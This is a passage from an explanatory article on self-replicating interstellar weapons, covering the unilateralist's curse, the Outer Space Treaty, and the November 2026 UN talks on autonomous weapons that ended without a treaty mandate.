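| 200 | 130,000 | 0.20% | 0.16% | +0.04% |
| 300 | 450,000 | 0.30% | 0.54% | −0.24% |

In this example the best radius is about 130 light years, and a weapon that spread past 220 light years would do its sender more harm than good. The percentages are illustrative. A frightened sender could object that a distant rival may expand and come closer. If danger did not fall with distance, benefit and risk would grow together and the sender would have no reason to limit the weapon's spread.

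Corbet says the weakest link in his argument is that every civilisation might have to make the same choice. He also accepts that a civilisation with few neighbours would have strong reasons to keep searching, because each discovery would be very interesting.

### When one group can decide for everyone

Forgan objects that a ban assumes civilisations are "unified in purpose and execution", which humanity has repeatedly shown to be false. He argues that once technology passes a certain point, a very small number of people could illegally build a fleet of self-replicating probes. Many groups would then each judge whether launching serves their own interests. A government might estimate the risks correctly and decide against launching, but a company, an army or a private group might estimate them differently.

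In 2016, the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. When several parties can each take an action alone, and nobody can undo it, the action happens if even one of them thinks it worthwhile. The decision therefore falls to the most optimistic party, who is likely to be too optimistic, even if everyone means well and nobody is unusually careless.

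Suppose launching would remove a 0.5% danger but add a 0.8% danger, making it a mistake. Each group that could launch estimates the added danger independently, and about two thirds of these estimates fall within 0.15 percentage points of the true value. A group launches if its estimate is below 0.5%.

| Groups able to launch | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 90% |
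| 1,000 | practically 100% |

These figures are illustrative and assume independent, normally distributed errors. Groups that shared their data would tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more groups would raise the chance of a launch by less. Some groups might also launch for reasons unrelated to survival, such as revenge or religious belief, which would make a launch more likely.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which a group that could act alone gives weight to the judgement of the others. In the example with ten groups, requiring at least three to agree would cut the chance of a mistaken launch from 21% to about 0.1%. The principle works only if the groups know about each other and can talk, so it can't help civilisations that have never met. Within one civilisation, somebody would also have to stop any group that ignored it.

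A secret project would be easier to detect on Earth than far away in space. Ellery cites an estimate that machines copying themselves unchecked on Earth would warm the planet by at least 4 °C within two years, which people would notice. A group that built one machine and sent it to a distant asteroid to copy itself would give much less warning.

### What the law covers

No treaty mentions self-replicating weapons, but two bodies of law come close to covering them. The older is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It was written for spacecraft that stay as they were built, and several of its rules become hard to apply once a machine makes copies of itself.

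Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bars the parties from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth, on celestial bodies, or in space "in any other manner". The treaty does not define weapons of mass destruction, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, people commonly take the term to cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A machine that killed by collision might therefore fall outside the ban, even if it could kill everyone on a planet.

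The same article reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes and forbids military installations and weapons tests on them. If asteroids count as celestial bodies, the sender would breach the treaty once the weapon built an arms factory on one to make its first copies, even if the launch was legal.

Article VI makes each state responsible for what its private groups do in space, and requires the state to authorise and continuously supervise their activities. This is the part of the treaty that comes closest to addressing Forgan's small group, since it obliges governments to control launches from their own territory. But no government could continuously supervise a machine 500 light years away.

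Article VII makes a state liable for damage that an object it launches, or the object's parts, cause to another party or its people. A victim would have trouble applying this to the weapon's descendants. A machine built from an asteroid may contain nothing from Earth, so the sender could argue that it did not launch it. But the article also covers a state that "procures" a launch, and the victim could reply that the sender did this for every copy by writing the instructions. Under Article VIII, landing or constructing a space object on a celestial body does not change who owns it, which might help the victim show whose machine it was. An alien civilisation could not claim, since only parties to the treaty can.

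Other articles could help before a launch. Article IX requires a state to consult others if it has reason to think its plans might harmfully interfere with their peaceful activities in space. An optimistic government might then hear other judgements before it acted. Article XII opens installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. But under Article XVI, a state can leave the treaty a year after giving notice, and any interstellar flight would take far longer than that.

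The other body of law concerns autonomous weapons, which a United Nations definition describes as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A self-replicating weapon would fit that description. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose landmine protocol sets limits on self-destruction. In November 2026, the convention's 128 parties held a review conference in Geneva that many hoped would open negotiations on a binding treaty.

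The conference ended on 21 November without doing so. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward".

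Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the text grew weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants binding rules, and his account of the closed meeting relies partly on what delegates reportedly said. But ABC News reports the same main result in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

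The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. This is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which the group most willing to launch decides whether a launch happens. A majority vote would make a rule easier to adopt, but the rule would not bind states that refused to join.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. A self-replicating weapon at another star could not meet that standard, because its choice of target would take years to reach a human reviewer. A treaty based on that standard would therefore forbid the weapon without having to mention self-replication or space.

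Løvold concludes that governments wanting such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s by negotiating the Mine Ban Treaty outside the convention. Russia and the United States never joined it. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, the treaty would not bind two of the states best placed to build a self-replicating weapon.
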